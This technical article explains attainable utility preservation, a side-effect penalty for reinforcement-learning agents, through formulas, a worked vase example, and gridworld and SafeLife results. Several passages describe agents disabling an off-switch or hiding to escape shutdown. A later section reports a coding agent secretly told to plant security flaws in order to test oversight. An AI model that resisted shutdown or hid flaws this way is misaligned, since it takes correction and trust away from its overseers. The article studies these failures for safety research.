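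$$\text{PENALTY}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right|.$$

The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for the no-op, so the penalty compares each action with doing nothing at that step, and doing nothing always has a penalty of zero. Turner pointed out on AXRP that this comparison is the agent's only hint about what its designers want, which is that inaction would keep the right goal within reach. Some environments don't have a no-op. Turner's example was a branching tree in which the agent must always move forward and every move closes off some branches.

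The raw penalty depends on arbitrary units. If the designers multiply an auxiliary reward function by ten, the same policy remains the best one for it, but its share of the penalty grows tenfold. To remove this effect, the agent divides by the total auxiliary reward it could collect after doing nothing:

$$\text{SCALE}(s) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing).$$

The result is roughly the fraction of its total ability that the action would change. The agent then maximises an adjusted reward, $R_{\text{AUP}}$, which for action $a$ in state $s$ equals

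$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\text{SCALE}(s)}\,\text{PENALTY}(s,a),$$

where $\lambda \geq 0$ sets the weight of the penalty. Turner and colleagues loosely interpret $\lambda$ as the designers' belief about how wrong $R$ might be.

A weakness of this scale is that it changes when a constant is added to an auxiliary reward function, even though the function's best policy stays the same. Adding a positive constant raises every Q-value, so the scale grows while the unscaled penalty doesn't change. With a discount rate of 0.996, adding 1 to the reward adds 250 to each Q-value. Turner and colleagues therefore mention dividing by the penalty for some mild action instead, which cancels out the constant, but their experiments used the sum.

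The agent learns everything from the same experience. Suppose it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and arrives in $s'$. For each auxiliary function, and for $R_{\text{AUP}}$ as well, it computes a target and moves its estimate towards it:

$$Q' = R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_{R_i}(s',a'),$$
$$Q_{R_i}(s,a) \leftarrow Q_{R_i}(s,a) + \alpha\left(Q' - Q_{R_i}(s,a)\right).$$

The learning rate $\alpha$ is the fraction of the way that the estimate moves toward its new target. With 30 auxiliary functions, each step in the world updates 31 tables. The last table guides the agent's behaviour. Its reward, $R_{\text{AUP}}$, depends on the other 30 tables, so this reward keeps changing while the agent learns. Turner and colleagues prove that learning still converges if the world has finitely many states and actions and the usual conditions on exploration and learning rate hold. The auxiliary estimates converge,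 so the penalty and the scale do too, and so does the Q-function for $R_{\text{AUP}}$.

### The vase with three random goals

The penalty in the robot and vase example from the opening section can be calculated by hand. The robot is in Start, the short way leads to Broken, the long way leads to Across, and the discount rate is 0.9. Suppose a random draw produced these three auxiliary reward functions.

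| | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward per step in Start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Reward per step in Across | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Reward per step in Broken | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Q-value of wait | 8.00 | 7.67 | 6.62 |
| Q-value of long | 7.55 | 8.30 | 6.26 |
| Q-value of short | 1.70 | 3.80 | 6.80 |

Under goal 1, the robot does best by staying in Start, which has a Q-value of 0.8 / (1 − 0.9) = 8. If it breaks the vase, it collects 0.8 for the current step and then 0.1 per step forever. Those later rewards total 1 when valued from the next step, or 0.9 when discounted to the current one, so breaking the vase has a Q-value of 0.8 + 0.9 = 1.7.

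Breaking the vase changes the three Q-values by 6.30, 3.87 and 0.18, a total of 10.35. The detour changes them by 0.45, 0.63 and 0.36, a total of 1.44. The scale, which represents the robot's total ability, is 8.00 + 7.67 + 6.62 = 22.29, so the total change is about 46% of the scale for breaking the vase and about 6% for the detour.

Before the penalty, the short way was worth 9 and the detour 8.9. With $\lambda = 0.67$, the penalty takes 0.31 from the first and 0.04 from the second, leaving 8.69 and 8.86. The robot incurs no further penalty afterwards, because it waits on the far side. It therefore goes around the vase, and would do so for any $\lambda$ above 0.25.

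The detour brings the robot closer to the state that goal 2 rewards most, and this gain adds to the penalty just as the losses on goals 1 and 3 do. Goal 3 also shows a risk of choosing auxiliary functions at random. It happens to reward broken vases, so breaking the vase changes its Q-value half as much as the detour does. If goal 3 were the only auxiliary function, the detour would have the larger penalty, and no value of $\lambda$ would make it the better way across the room. One such function matters less when there are several random ones, and five were enough in Turner's gridworlds.

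The penalty also depends on the discount rate. At 0.9, moving across the room incurs a noticeable penalty, because what a short-sighted agent can achieve depends heavily on where it is standing. If the discount rate rises to 0.996, the detour's penalty falls from 6% of the scale to about 0.3%, while the penalty for breaking the vase stays near 50%. Turner and colleagues saw the same pattern in the gridworlds, where low discount rates led to large penalties for ordinary movement. The best value in the Options gridworld was about 0.996, and performance declined beyond that because the agent needed more experience to learn the Q-values.

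### What lambda sets

The vase robot would keep crossing the room until $\lambda$ reached about 138, since it collects reward on the far side forever. Turner's gridworlds have a much lower limit. In most of them the agent earns a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal square, and the episode ends there. Once the episode is over, the agent can't collect any auxiliary reward, so the Q-value of stepping onto the goal is zero for every auxiliary function. The penalty for that step is then

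$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left| 0 - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing) \right| = \text{SCALE}(s),$$

and dividing by the scale gives exactly 1. The net reward for reaching the goal is $1 - \lambda$.

If $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the penalty for reaching the goal exceeds the reward, while doing nothing has no penalty. The agent therefore never ends the episode at the goal, whatever the random functions or the gridworld. The scale exists to give $\lambda$ the same upper limit in every case, as long as the task reward is 1. If the designers multiplied the task reward by ten, they would also have to multiply $\lambda$ by ten to get the same behaviour. The penalty is also crude, because it is as large for finishing the task as it would be for being destroyed.

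In Options, side effects began to appear as $\lambda$ became small. Turner and colleagues conclude that a designer can "seemingly" start with a high $\lambda$ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which reduces the risk of deploying an agent that isn't careful enough. Lindner and colleagues doubt that this works in general because a single reduction may skip the safe range, as Armstrong and Levinstein had warned. The risk is greatest in chaotic environments, where a $\lambda$ low enough to let the agent move may be too low to prevent real damage.

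Turner raised a different worry on AXRP. Even if $\lambda$ reliably controlled how much impact an AI system may have, competing firms would have a reason to allow a little more each time, and Turner expected someone to allow too much.

### Why gains count as well as losses

Relative reachability, in its original form, counts only losses, while attainable utility preservation also counts gains. Although nobody minds if the agent becomes better at pursuing the correct goal, Turner and colleagues justify counting gains with the repeated game, in which the designers must be able to install the correct goal and may have to switch the agent off to do so.

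An agent that predicts it will shut down if it does nothing has a reason to escape, perhaps by hiding in the factory, because it earns no task reward once shut down. Compared with shutdown, escaping raises the agent's Q-value for practically every auxiliary function. A penalty that counts only decreases is therefore zero, and the agent hides. A penalty on absolute change is as large as it can be, because escaping preserves everything the agent could achieve before, while shutdown would leave it unable to achieve anything.

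If the agent would stay on by default, shutting itself down destroys all its attainable utility and incurs as large a penalty as the escape did. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to accept shutdown only when shutdown is the default. Turner's 2018 post aimed for this behaviour when it named self-protection as a target. The behaviour makes AUP relevant to convergent instrumental goals as well as to side effects such as broken vases.

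Krakovna and colleagues observe that penalizing gains as well as losses can hinder an agent from making desirable changes more than a decrease-only penalty would. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant and discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide. People would want it to do so, but an impact penalty discourages it. They also describe a penalty on the mass of waste the plant releases, which would lead the system to prefer a reaction that produces a little toxic waste to one that produces a lot of harmless oxygen. Changing $\lambda$ wouldn't help, since it can only make the plant more or less active. AUP could distinguish good changes from bad ones if its auxiliary functions reflected what people value, but then someone would have to write those functions correctly, which the penalty was meant to avoid.

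Accepting shutdown does not make an agent fully *corrigible*, the usual word for an agent that doesn't resist correction. An agent could leave its off-switch alone and manipulate the people who might use it. On AXRP, Turner said that AUP helps against manipulation only where manipulation is a means of gaining power, and advised against calling a capable AUP agent corrigible. In 2018, Turner had considered redefining "doing nothing" for such an agent as pressing a button that asks engineers to inspect its plan, then waiting for a month or two. The engineers would shut the agent down if they disliked the plan, so a bad plan would leave it with little power by default.

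*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) handles the two concerns separately. One term in its objective rewards the agent for keeping its off-switch within human reach, and another covers caution about irreversible impact. The terms are ranked, with the task last, so the agent may improve its task performance only in ways that don't reduce any higher-ranked term. AUP uses a single penalty for both concerns, and a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

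### An off-switch for the price of one point

The agent must measure gains at the right time as well as count them. In the off-switch example from the previous section, a one-step comparison gives a value of 250 for disabling the switch and 249 for doing nothing.

The scaled penalty is one point out of 249, or 0.4%, so with $\lambda = 0.67$ the agent loses only about 0.003. Reaching the goal afterwards gives a net reward of 0.33, so the agent disables the switch and collects it. The same happens whenever the best next move would undo the effect of waiting, because waiting then looks almost as good as acting.

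With inaction rollouts, the agent compares 250 with 0. If the scale stays at 249, the penalty for disabling the switch is about 0.67. Reaching the goal adds another 0.67, so the total penalty exceeds the task reward of 1, and the agent does nothing and lets itself be shut down. It would go back to disabling the switch if $\lambda$ fell below about a half, so even with rollouts, passing the test depends on choosing $\lambda$ well.

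Rollouts require a model of the environment, and they can distort the penalty. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an agent considering a jump. In the simulated future, the agent jumps and then does nothing, so it can't prepare for its landing and is penalized for a crash that it would have avoided. They suggest simulating the agent's current policy instead of inaction. Turner described a similar flaw on AXRP. An agent that plans to open a door and close it behind itself is penalized first for the damage that an open door would have caused, and then again for closing the door.

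### Five gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small worlds. They designed the off-switch world, Correction, and took the other four from earlier work. Each world corresponds to something that could go wrong in a factory.

| World | Task | Side effect to avoid | Factory version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Reach the goal | Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Wedging objects where nobody can get them out |
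| Damage | Reach the goal | Bumping into a person who paces back and forth | Injuring workers |
| Correction | Reach the goal | Disabling the off-switch | Resisting correction while painting vases the wrong colour |
| Offset | Push a vase off a conveyor belt | Putting the vase back on the belt | Building a car and taking it apart at once |
| Interference | Reach the goal | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Getting in the way of workers |

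The agent can move in four directions or do nothing. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or after 20 steps. In Correction, it also ends after two steps if the agent hasn't disabled the switch. Reaching the goal takes longer than that, so the agent can do it only by disabling the switch. The best outcome is for the episode to end with the task unfinished.

The agent earns 1 for completing the task in every world. The researchers keep a separate score, hidden from the agent, that also subtracts 2 for the side effect. An agent that completes the task and causes the side effect scores −1, which is worse than the 0 for doing nothing.

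The standard settings were 30 random auxiliary functions, a discount rate of 0.996, $\lambda = 0.67$ and a learning rate of 1. The learning agent explored at random for 4,000 episodes. For the next 2,000, it took a random action one time in five and otherwise took the action it rated best. The researchers then evaluated the learned policy.

This agent is called Model-free AUP because it has no model of the world and compares only one step ahead. The agent called simply AUP has a perfect model of the environment and plans nine steps ahead, with inaction rollouts that run to the ninth step. It uses the auxiliary Q-values that Model-free AUP has learned. Three other variants each change one design choice in this planner. "Standard" is an ordinary Q-learning agent with no penalty.

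The researchers also tested the 2018 form of relative reachability, which uses the inaction baseline and penalizes only decreases. Each of its auxiliary functions rewards a single state. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.2 to match the earlier results of Krakovna's team.

| Agent | Difference from AUP | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | none | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
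| Relative reachability | inaction baseline, decreases only, one function per state | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| Standard | no penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| Model-free AUP | learns without a model, compares one step ahead | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Starting state AUP | compares with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction AUP | compares with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
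| Decrease AUP | counts losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |

A pass means achieving the best available outcome at suitable settings. The exact rollout length didn't affect the results, as long as the rollouts were long enough to include the relevant event.

Every agent with a penalty passes Options and Damage, so the results there show that a penalty helps but don't distinguish between versions. The agent with no penalty already passes Offset and Interference, which test whether a penalty makes behaviour worse. Both AUP failures in these two worlds come from the baseline. Inaction AUP puts the rescued vase back on the belt, and Starting state AUP blocks the pallet because its arrival would change the world from its starting state.

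Correction is the hardest test, and agents fail it for different reasons. Decrease AUP penalizes only drops in auxiliary Q-values, and escaping shutdown doesn't lower any of them, so it incurs no penalty. Model-free AUP also penalizes gains, but it compares only one step ahead and so misses delayed effects. Turner and colleagues attribute Starting state AUP's failure to delayed effects too, presumably because the agent can still disable the switch in the starting state, so its prospects there are nearly as good as after disabling it. Model-free AUP and Starting state AUP leave the switch alone only when $\lambda$ exceeds 1, but an agent with such a high $\lambda$ has no reason to reach the goal and therefore no reason to avoid shutdown.

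The full AUP agent's success in Correction therefore depends on counting gains, comparing over several steps, and having a perfect model in which to simulate those steps. The agent that had to learn from experience failed in Correction.

Krakovna's team found the same difference between decrease-only and absolute penalties in its own off-switch world, but not in another gridworld, where an interrupted agent gets stuck instead of reaching the end of the episode. Whether an AUP-like agent accepts interruption may thus depend on how the environment represents it.

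The teams disagree about the starting state baseline. In Krakovna's experiments, the agent left the switch alone under every penalty with that baseline, and the paper suggests that this is because disabling the switch is irreversible. The penalty weights may also explain part of the disagreement. Krakovna's team tuned the weight separately for each penalty and world and tried very large values, and Turner's agent also behaves well once its weight is large enough.

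Relative reachability's two failures have the same causes as those of Decrease AUP and Inaction AUP. Turner and colleagues therefore expected it to pass all five worlds with the stepwise baseline and absolute change, but they didn't run that version. Results from Krakovna and colleagues make this plausible, since stepwise relative reachability passed all three worlds in which they tried it, but they didn't test it with an off-switch either. In the five worlds, AUP's advantage seems to come from its baseline and its use of absolute change, not from measuring attainable rewards instead of reachable states.

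Turner and colleagues expected attainable rewards to matter more in larger worlds. Relative reachability needs an estimate of how easily the agent can get from one state to another for every pair of states, so a world with a thousand states requires a million estimates. AUP needs one Q-function for each auxiliary reward, however many states there are. Designers could also choose the auxiliary rewards, for example by training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets, and keeping the three Q-functions. When they gave the agent a more ambitious task, it would be penalized for damaging vases, making messes or interfering with the equipment, and nobody would have to list those effects.

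Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Turner what would happen to random goals in a world made of countless gas particles. People care about the temperature and pressure of the air, not the positions of individual molecules, but a reward function drawn at random over complete states would mostly concern the molecules. Turner replied that the auxiliary rewards should have the same form as the task reward, which would probably refer to objects and other broad features instead of the full state of the world. Designers then don't have to specify which effects are bad, but they still have to choose the terms in which the agent describes the world.

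## Testing the penalty in SafeLife

AUP passed its first tests in worlds that each had a few dozen states and one deliberately included side effect. *SafeLife 1.0* offered a much messier setting, with many fragile things on the board and a reward that ignores them. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley built it at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit organisation, to test whether an agent can learn to leave such things alone.

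### Fragile patterns on a changing board

SafeLife takes its physics from Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. Each cell has eight neighbours, counting diagonals, and all cells update together at every step. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbours comes to life. A living cell with fewer than two or more than three living neighbours dies. Every other cell stays as it was.

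A two-by-two block of living cells is stable under these rules because each cell has three living neighbours. If an agent removes one cell and walks away, the empty cell has three living neighbours and comes back to life. If the agent removes two, the remaining two have one neighbour each and die at the next step. In larger patterns, the damage can keep spreading long after the agent has left. The agent also freezes the eight cells around it, so it can disrupt a moving pattern by walking up to it.

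The agent moves in four directions and can create or destroy a living cell next to it. In the creation tasks it earns three points for each living cell it adds to a marked blue square, and in the removal tasks it earns one point for each red cell it clears. It loses these points if its work is undone. Reaching the exit earns one more point, and in many levels the exit opens only when the agent has done enough of its task. Some levels contain *spawners*, which randomly create new yellow cells, making the board unpredictable.

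Green patterns are scattered among the blue squares and red cells. Like the vase in the usual example of a side effect, they don't affect the reward, so an agent can destroy any number of them on the way to its goal without losing points.

The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of an episode differ from those that would have been there without the agent. The program runs a copy of the starting board without the agent for as many steps as the episode lasted. Because a board with spawners has many possible futures, it then records 1,000 further states of both boards and maps how often each cell is green on each board. The score is the *earth-mover distance* between the two maps, which is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. Moving a cell by $d$ squares adds $\tanh(d/5)$ to the total, about 0.2 for one square and 0.76 for five, and a cell that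 disappears adds 1. A perfect score is zero. Turner and colleagues report that disturbing a green pattern usually adds 4, the same as losing a two-by-two block.

This score uses the inaction baseline, which encourages offsetting when it serves as a training penalty. That problem does not arise here because the agent never receives the score. Wainwright and Eckersley insisted on this separation because they wanted to test whether the agent avoids damage nobody has described to it. Training it specifically to spare green cells would have defeated that purpose.

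They also tried the simplest penalty, which deducts $\lambda$ for every cell that differs from its starting state. In creation levels without spawners, a $\lambda$ of 1 cut green side effects from 0.35 to 0.21 of the possible maximum, while task performance fell from 0.48 to 0.42. In the removal task with spawners, even a $\lambda$ of 0.5 raised the disruption of yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agent kept destroying the new cells to return the board to its starting state. Krakovna's team had found the same interference on a smaller scale with the sushi dish.

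### One learned goal instead of thirty random ones

In the gridworlds, AUP kept tables with a value for every action in every state and drew a random reward for each state. SafeLife has billions of states, so an agent would rarely visit the same one twice and the tables would stay almost empty. A neural network can estimate values for states it hasn't visited, but it needs similar states to have related rewards, and rewards drawn independently for each state are unrelated.

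Turner and colleagues replaced the random numbers with the output of an *autoencoder*, a pair of networks that learn to compress data and then rebuild it. The encoder turns each screen into a short code, and the decoder tries to restore the screen from the code alone. Their encoder reduced each screen to a single number, which they used as the only auxiliary reward.

Training took five million steps. For the first 100,000, the agent acted at random in its training levels to collect screens for the autoencoder. Over the next million, a Q-network learned to predict how much auxiliary reward the agent could collect after each action. Turner and colleagues then froze that network and trained a new policy on the task for 3.9 million steps, subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an action changed the auxiliary Q-value compared with doing nothing. They raised $\lambda$ gradually from 0.001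 to 0.1, because an agent that faces a large penalty from the start settles on doing nothing before it has learned how to earn reward.

The auxiliary reward was not designed to protect green cells. It came from an encoder that was trained only on shrunken greyscale images from random exploration and reduced each image to a single number. It is unclear what that number measures, though it presumably tracks something coarse, such as how much of the screen is filled. Turner and colleagues left the interpretation of the auxiliary Q-values to later work.

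The SafeLife version also differs from the gridworld version in two ways that affect what the results can show. It has no scale to divide by, so the rule that $\lambda$ must stay below 1 no longer applies. It also has no inaction rollouts, because the agent has no perfect model of the board in which to run them. Instead, it compares one step ahead, as Model-free AUP did when it disabled the off-switch in Correction. SafeLife has no off-switch, so success there is evidence about side effects but not about whether the penalty makes an agent accept shutdown.

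A short theorem in the same paper explains why the penalty should be lenient towards changes that the agent can undo. Suppose the agent can get from state $s$ to state $s'$ in $k_1$ steps and back in $k_2$ steps, with certainty. Then for any reward function with values between 0 and 1,

$$\left|V^*_R(s) - V^*_R(s')\right| \le \frac{1-\gamma^{\max(k_1,k_2)}}{1-\gamma}.$$

The discount rate in SafeLife was 0.97, so a change that takes one step to make and one to undo can shift attainable utility by at most 1. The limit is 8.8 for a change that takes ten steps each way and 33 for an irreversible one. The penalty for pushing a crate aside is therefore small if the agent can push it back, whereas a penalty that counts changed cells treats the moved crate like a destroyed pattern.

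### Four tasks, five agents

Turner and colleagues compared AUP with four other agents. The first used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that improves a policy in small steps, with no side-effect penalty. The second used a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural-network version of Q-learning, also without a penalty. All the other agents were trained with PPO. The third used AUP with a cruder auxiliary reward, which replaced the autoencoder with a randomly weighted sum of the shrunken screen's pixels. The fourth had a penalty on the number of cells that differed from the starting state, similar to one that Wainwright and Eckersley had tried.

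For each of four tasks, the researchers generated four sets of eight levels. They trained the agents several times on each set, usually with five random seeds. *Append-still-easy* and *append-still* are creation tasks without spawners, and *append-still* has more green cells to avoid. *Append-spawn* adds spawners. *Prune-still-easy* is a removal task on a still board.

| Task | AUP's side effects, relative to PPO | AUP's reward, relative to PPO | Penalty on changed cells |
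|---|---|---|---|
| append-still-easy | 27.8% | higher | few side effects, less reward than AUP |
| prune-still-easy | about 75% | about the same | far fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-still | 63% | lower | fewer side effects than AUP, less reward |
| append-spawn | 39% | 111% | usually no reward at all |

The result in append-spawn is the most convincing. The penalty on changed cells fails there because the board changes constantly without the agent, and the penalised agent wandered erratically. AUP's stepwise baseline doesn't penalise the agent for what the spawners do. The AUP agent disturbed less than half as many green cells as PPO and finished in two-thirds of the time. All agents first practised on the easy creation levels, and because of its extra preparation the AUP agent had only 1.9 million steps on append-spawn, against 3 million for PPO.

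The case for AUP is weaker on the still boards, where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. If the agent did nothing, the board would end as it started, so a penalty on changed cells is close to a penalty on the side-effect score itself. This simpler method protected green cells better than AUP in two of the three still tasks, but it earned less reward than AUP in all three. It needed six GPU-hours per run, compared with eight for AUP. A designer who was sure that the world was still and cared mostly about damage would reasonably pick the simpler method.

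Append-still was AUP's worst task for reward. The AUP agent earned less than either PPO or DQN, and its episodes averaged about 780 steps, compared with 472 for PPO. More green cells on the board mean more places where an efficient route does damage, so one would expect some loss of reward.

The gain in reward on two of the other tasks is more surprising. Adding a penalty can't improve an agent that already earns the most reward possible, but PPO's agents were earning less than that, and changing the reward can help an imperfect learner find a better policy. Turner and colleagues suggest that the penalty worked as a *shaping reward*, an extra signal that steers learning towards the task. Designers normally need to know the task to write a shaping reward, but this signal came from an autoencoder trained without the task reward. In append-still-easy, AUP spent its first 1.1 million steps on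 preparation and still caught up with PPO by step 2.5 million.

Comparing AUP with the random projection shows how much the autoencoder contributed. In prune-still-easy, the projection did no better than PPO on either measure. In append-still, it was slightly worse than AUP on both. Turner and colleagues contradict themselves on append-spawn. They first write that the projection did as poorly as DQN, then that it matched AUP's reward and removed 48% of PPO's side effects. Their discussion repeats the second claim. If that claim is correct, an almost arbitrary auxiliary reward is enough in some tasks but not others.

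### More goals and a heavier penalty

In the gridworlds, adding auxiliary functions reduced side effects, and the Options world needed about five. Turner and colleagues expected the same in SafeLife, so they tested one, two, four and eight auxiliary rewards in append-still-easy. One did well, and four and eight did worse. They suggest that a single reward works because destroying a pattern lowers the attainable utility of most goals, so almost any goal can be used to detect the damage.

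The researchers were surprised that larger sets of auxiliary rewards failed, but their description of the experiment suggests an ordinary reason. They varied the number of auxiliary rewards but kept the code at length one. Every auxiliary reward would then be the same number multiplied by some positive constant, and scaling a reward this way doesn't change which policy is best. Eight such rewards would amount to eight separately trained estimates of one goal, each with its own errors. If the experiment ran this way, it shows little about whether eight different goals protect the world better than one.

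They also tried longer codes of 4, 16 and 64 numbers. Longer codes mostly led to more side effects, and the researchers found that the Q-network had more trouble learning the resulting rewards. An auxiliary reward helps only if the agent can estimate its attainable utility well. This requirement wasn't apparent in the gridworlds, where a table can store the exact value of any goal.

Changing the penalty weight had more predictable effects. A final $\lambda$ of 0.5 made the agent more cautious than 0.1 did, and higher values made it stop moving. The usable range in SafeLife is therefore narrow, and its upper end is well below the limit that the scale guaranteed in the gridworlds.

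The same experiment partly answers the most serious objection to the main results, which is that the agents were tested on the eight levels they had trained on and may have learned only safe routes through those levels. Turner and colleagues varied the number of training levels from 8 to 16 to 32, and finally gave the agent a new level in every episode. Side effects rose with the number of levels, but even the worst AUP setting had fewer side effects than PPO at every number of levels. With a code of length 16, the agent cut side effects in constantly changing levels without getting less reward. This is evidence of generalisation, but only in the easiest creation task, and the researchers picked out that setting after seeing the results.

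Turner and colleagues tuned the method only on append-still-easy, then used the same settings on the other three tasks. This is a sound way to check that the tuning wasn't specific to one task, but it means that the most impressive figure, 27.8%, comes from the task used for tuning. The result was also weaker in the later experiment, which used the same task and default settings but newly drawn levels. There, AUP had just over half of PPO's side effects and 98% of its reward. Turner and colleagues note in an appendix that performance seems sensitive to which levels the generator produces. For this task, "about a quarter to a half of PPO's side effects" is a fairer summary than 27.8%.

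AUP also restrains only the trained policy. It doesn't limit the damage the agent does while learning, which would be a serious problem in a factory, though not in a simulator.

### What others did with the penalty

In the same year, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, took a different approach to SafeLife by training two agents. The first learned only to avoid side effects, using the penalty for changed cells that SafeLife can supply at every step. The second learned the task, with an extra penalty in its training objective that grew as its action probabilities moved away from the first agent's. Miret and colleagues also trained an agent of the first kind on a still removal task and reused it, without further training, to restrain an agent creating patterns on a board with spawners.

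They tested every method on 100 levels not used in training, which is stricter than AUP's main comparison, but they also used those levels to choose which version of each policy to report. Their method mostly matched a plain penalty on side effects and sometimes did better. In the removal task with spawners, the plain penalty produced an agent that did almost nothing, while their method's agent completed the task. They didn't compare their method directly with AUP. The safe agent also needs a signal that identifies side effects, whereas AUP's appeal was that it doesn't need one.

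In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) returned to small gridworlds and random auxiliary rewards. They based their worlds on a Chinese story in which the boy Sima Guang smashes a large water vat to save a child who has fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal, but vats stand in the way, and some have a person trapped inside. An AUP-style penalty counts only the agent's losses in attainable utility.

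In a world with an empty vat on the shortest route, the agent with the penalty left nearly every vat intact. In a matching world with a person in the vat, the agent without a penalty rescued the person 98.7% of the time, but only because it smashed whatever was in its way. The agent with the penalty rescued the person 0.3% of the time, because doing nothing has no penalty. Tong and colleagues then added a reward for improving the other person's prospects, which they estimated by applying the agent's own auxiliary Q-functions to that person's position. With this reward, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

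*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) describes the general problem underlying this, which is that the options AUP protects are the agent's own. These usually overlap with other people's options, since a smashed machine is useless to everyone, but they don't overlap at all with those of the person in the vat.

Turner and colleagues also did not address *partial observability*, where the agent can't see the whole state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* extends AUP to that case in theory. The agent's belief $b$ assigns a probability to each possible state and becomes $b'$ after the agent acts. Each auxiliary function $u_i$ scores states between 0 and 1, and $m_i(b)$ is its expected score under $b$. The penalty is the average of $|m_i(b') - m_i(b)|$ over the auxiliary functions.

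Here doing nothing leaves the world unchanged by definition, so the penalty in effect compares the agent with its present state. Such a penalty would ordinarily discourage an agent from letting itself be switched off, as Turner had pointed out to Krakovna. The framework avoids this by ranking deference to the human above the impact penalty.

Most agents in use in 2026 are language models that operate software tools, and measuring their side effects is its own field of research. *SABench*, the test set in *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), records separately whether an agent finished an ordinary task and whether it made any unauthorised changes. AUP can't be applied directly to language-model agents because they don't come with a Q-function for each of several auxiliary goals.

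Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted the penalty to such agents. They name three limits of the original: it requires optimal Q-functions for the auxiliary rewards, it gives no principled way to choose $\lambda$ for a desired level of safety, and it guarantees nothing about how often violations occur. They replace the Q-functions with any scores $q_i$ that a group of overseers can supply, such as ratings from smaller language models. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

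$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|,$$

where $U$ is the main agent's own preference and $a_0$ is a cautious default. After each decision, $\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$, where $\ell_t$ is the harm observed, $\alpha$ the tolerated rate of harm and $\eta$ a step size. The weight rises after a harmful action and drifts down after harmless ones. If the default is always harmless and every other action has some penalty, the long-run rate of harm can't exceed $\alpha$.

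On 300 real programming problems, the researchers secretly instructed a coding agent to hide a security flaw in its most thorough solution about half the time. With no oversight, the system accepted a flawed solution in 55% of cases and solved 29% of the problems. With a target of 5%, it accepted flawed solutions in exactly 5% of cases and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always taking the agent's least thorough solution, which never contained a flaw, would have solved 12%. The method controlled harm precisely, but at the 5% target it lost most of the benefit of the stronger solutions.

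Overman and Bayati also compared their method with a fixed $\lambda$ in a gridworld where the danger rises and falls with the seasons. Their method earned a reward of 70 and the fixed weight earned 62, at nearly equal rates of harm. A fixed weight should do worst when the danger changes, so the comparison supports adjusting $\lambda$ but doesn't show how much that would help elsewhere.

Their solution to the choice of $\lambda$ depends on somebody observing the harm soon after each action. Recognising harm when it happens is easier than listing it beforehand, but it still takes information that the SafeLife agent never had. The new penalty also keeps AUP's absolute value, so a solution that every overseer rates as safer than the default gets the same penalty as one they all rate as more dangerous by the same amount. AUP penalises gains to catch an agent that escapes shutdown, but that reason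 doesn't apply to a reviewer's score for a piece of code, because the score doesn't measure what the agent could go on to achieve.

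## Why random goals can stand in for power

AUP needed about five random auxiliary goals in the Options gridworld. In SafeLife, which is far larger, it needed only one, taken from an encoder. Turner remarked on AXRP that one might expect a bigger world, with more things to do in it, to need more random goals.

In the first AUP paper, Turner and colleagues inferred from the gridworld result that the optimal values of different reward functions are correlated, so a state that is good for one goal tends to be good for others. If the values were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random reward functions before finding one that discouraged side effects, but five were enough.

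### States that serve many goals

Simple cases make the idea plausible. An agent that dies can't pursue any goal, and a video-game character that picks up a speed boost can pursue nearly any goal better. The vase example shows how unrelated rewards can lead to related values. Goals 1 and 2 rewarded different states most, but breaking the vase greatly reduced the value of both because the robot could no longer reach either state. Only goal 3, which rewarded Broken most, was hardly affected.

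With three states and independent rewards, one random goal in three has its highest reward in Broken. The chance that five random goals all do is 1 in 243. A set of five will therefore almost always include at least one goal that the damage sets back badly, even if none of them resembles the designers' intended goal. This depends on the share of goals that the damage affects, which need not shrink as the world grows.

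A bound in Turner's thesis makes a similar point. The auxiliary functions are a random sample, and the average change across them estimates the average change across the whole distribution. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that attainable utility is multiplied by $1-\gamma$, which puts it on the same scale. For any one action in any one state, the probability that $n$ sampled functions give an estimate that is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most

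$$2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}.$$

The number of states doesn't appear in the formula, but the guarantee is weak for small samples. Being 95% sure of an error below 0.1 requires 185 functions, and with five functions the bound still allows an error of at least 0.5 almost one time in six.

Neither calculation fully explains SafeLife, which used only one auxiliary function. If that function's rewards were independent across states and destroying a pattern made half the reachable states unreachable, the best state would remain reachable half the time, so the function's optimal value would reflect the loss only about half the time. But the reward came from an encoder and presumably gave similar values to similar boards. Turner and colleagues suspected that optimal value is "heavily correlated across reward functions" in SafeLife as well, but one encoder reward is weak evidence about reward functions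 in general. Turner's thesis still lists the success of a single function as an open question.

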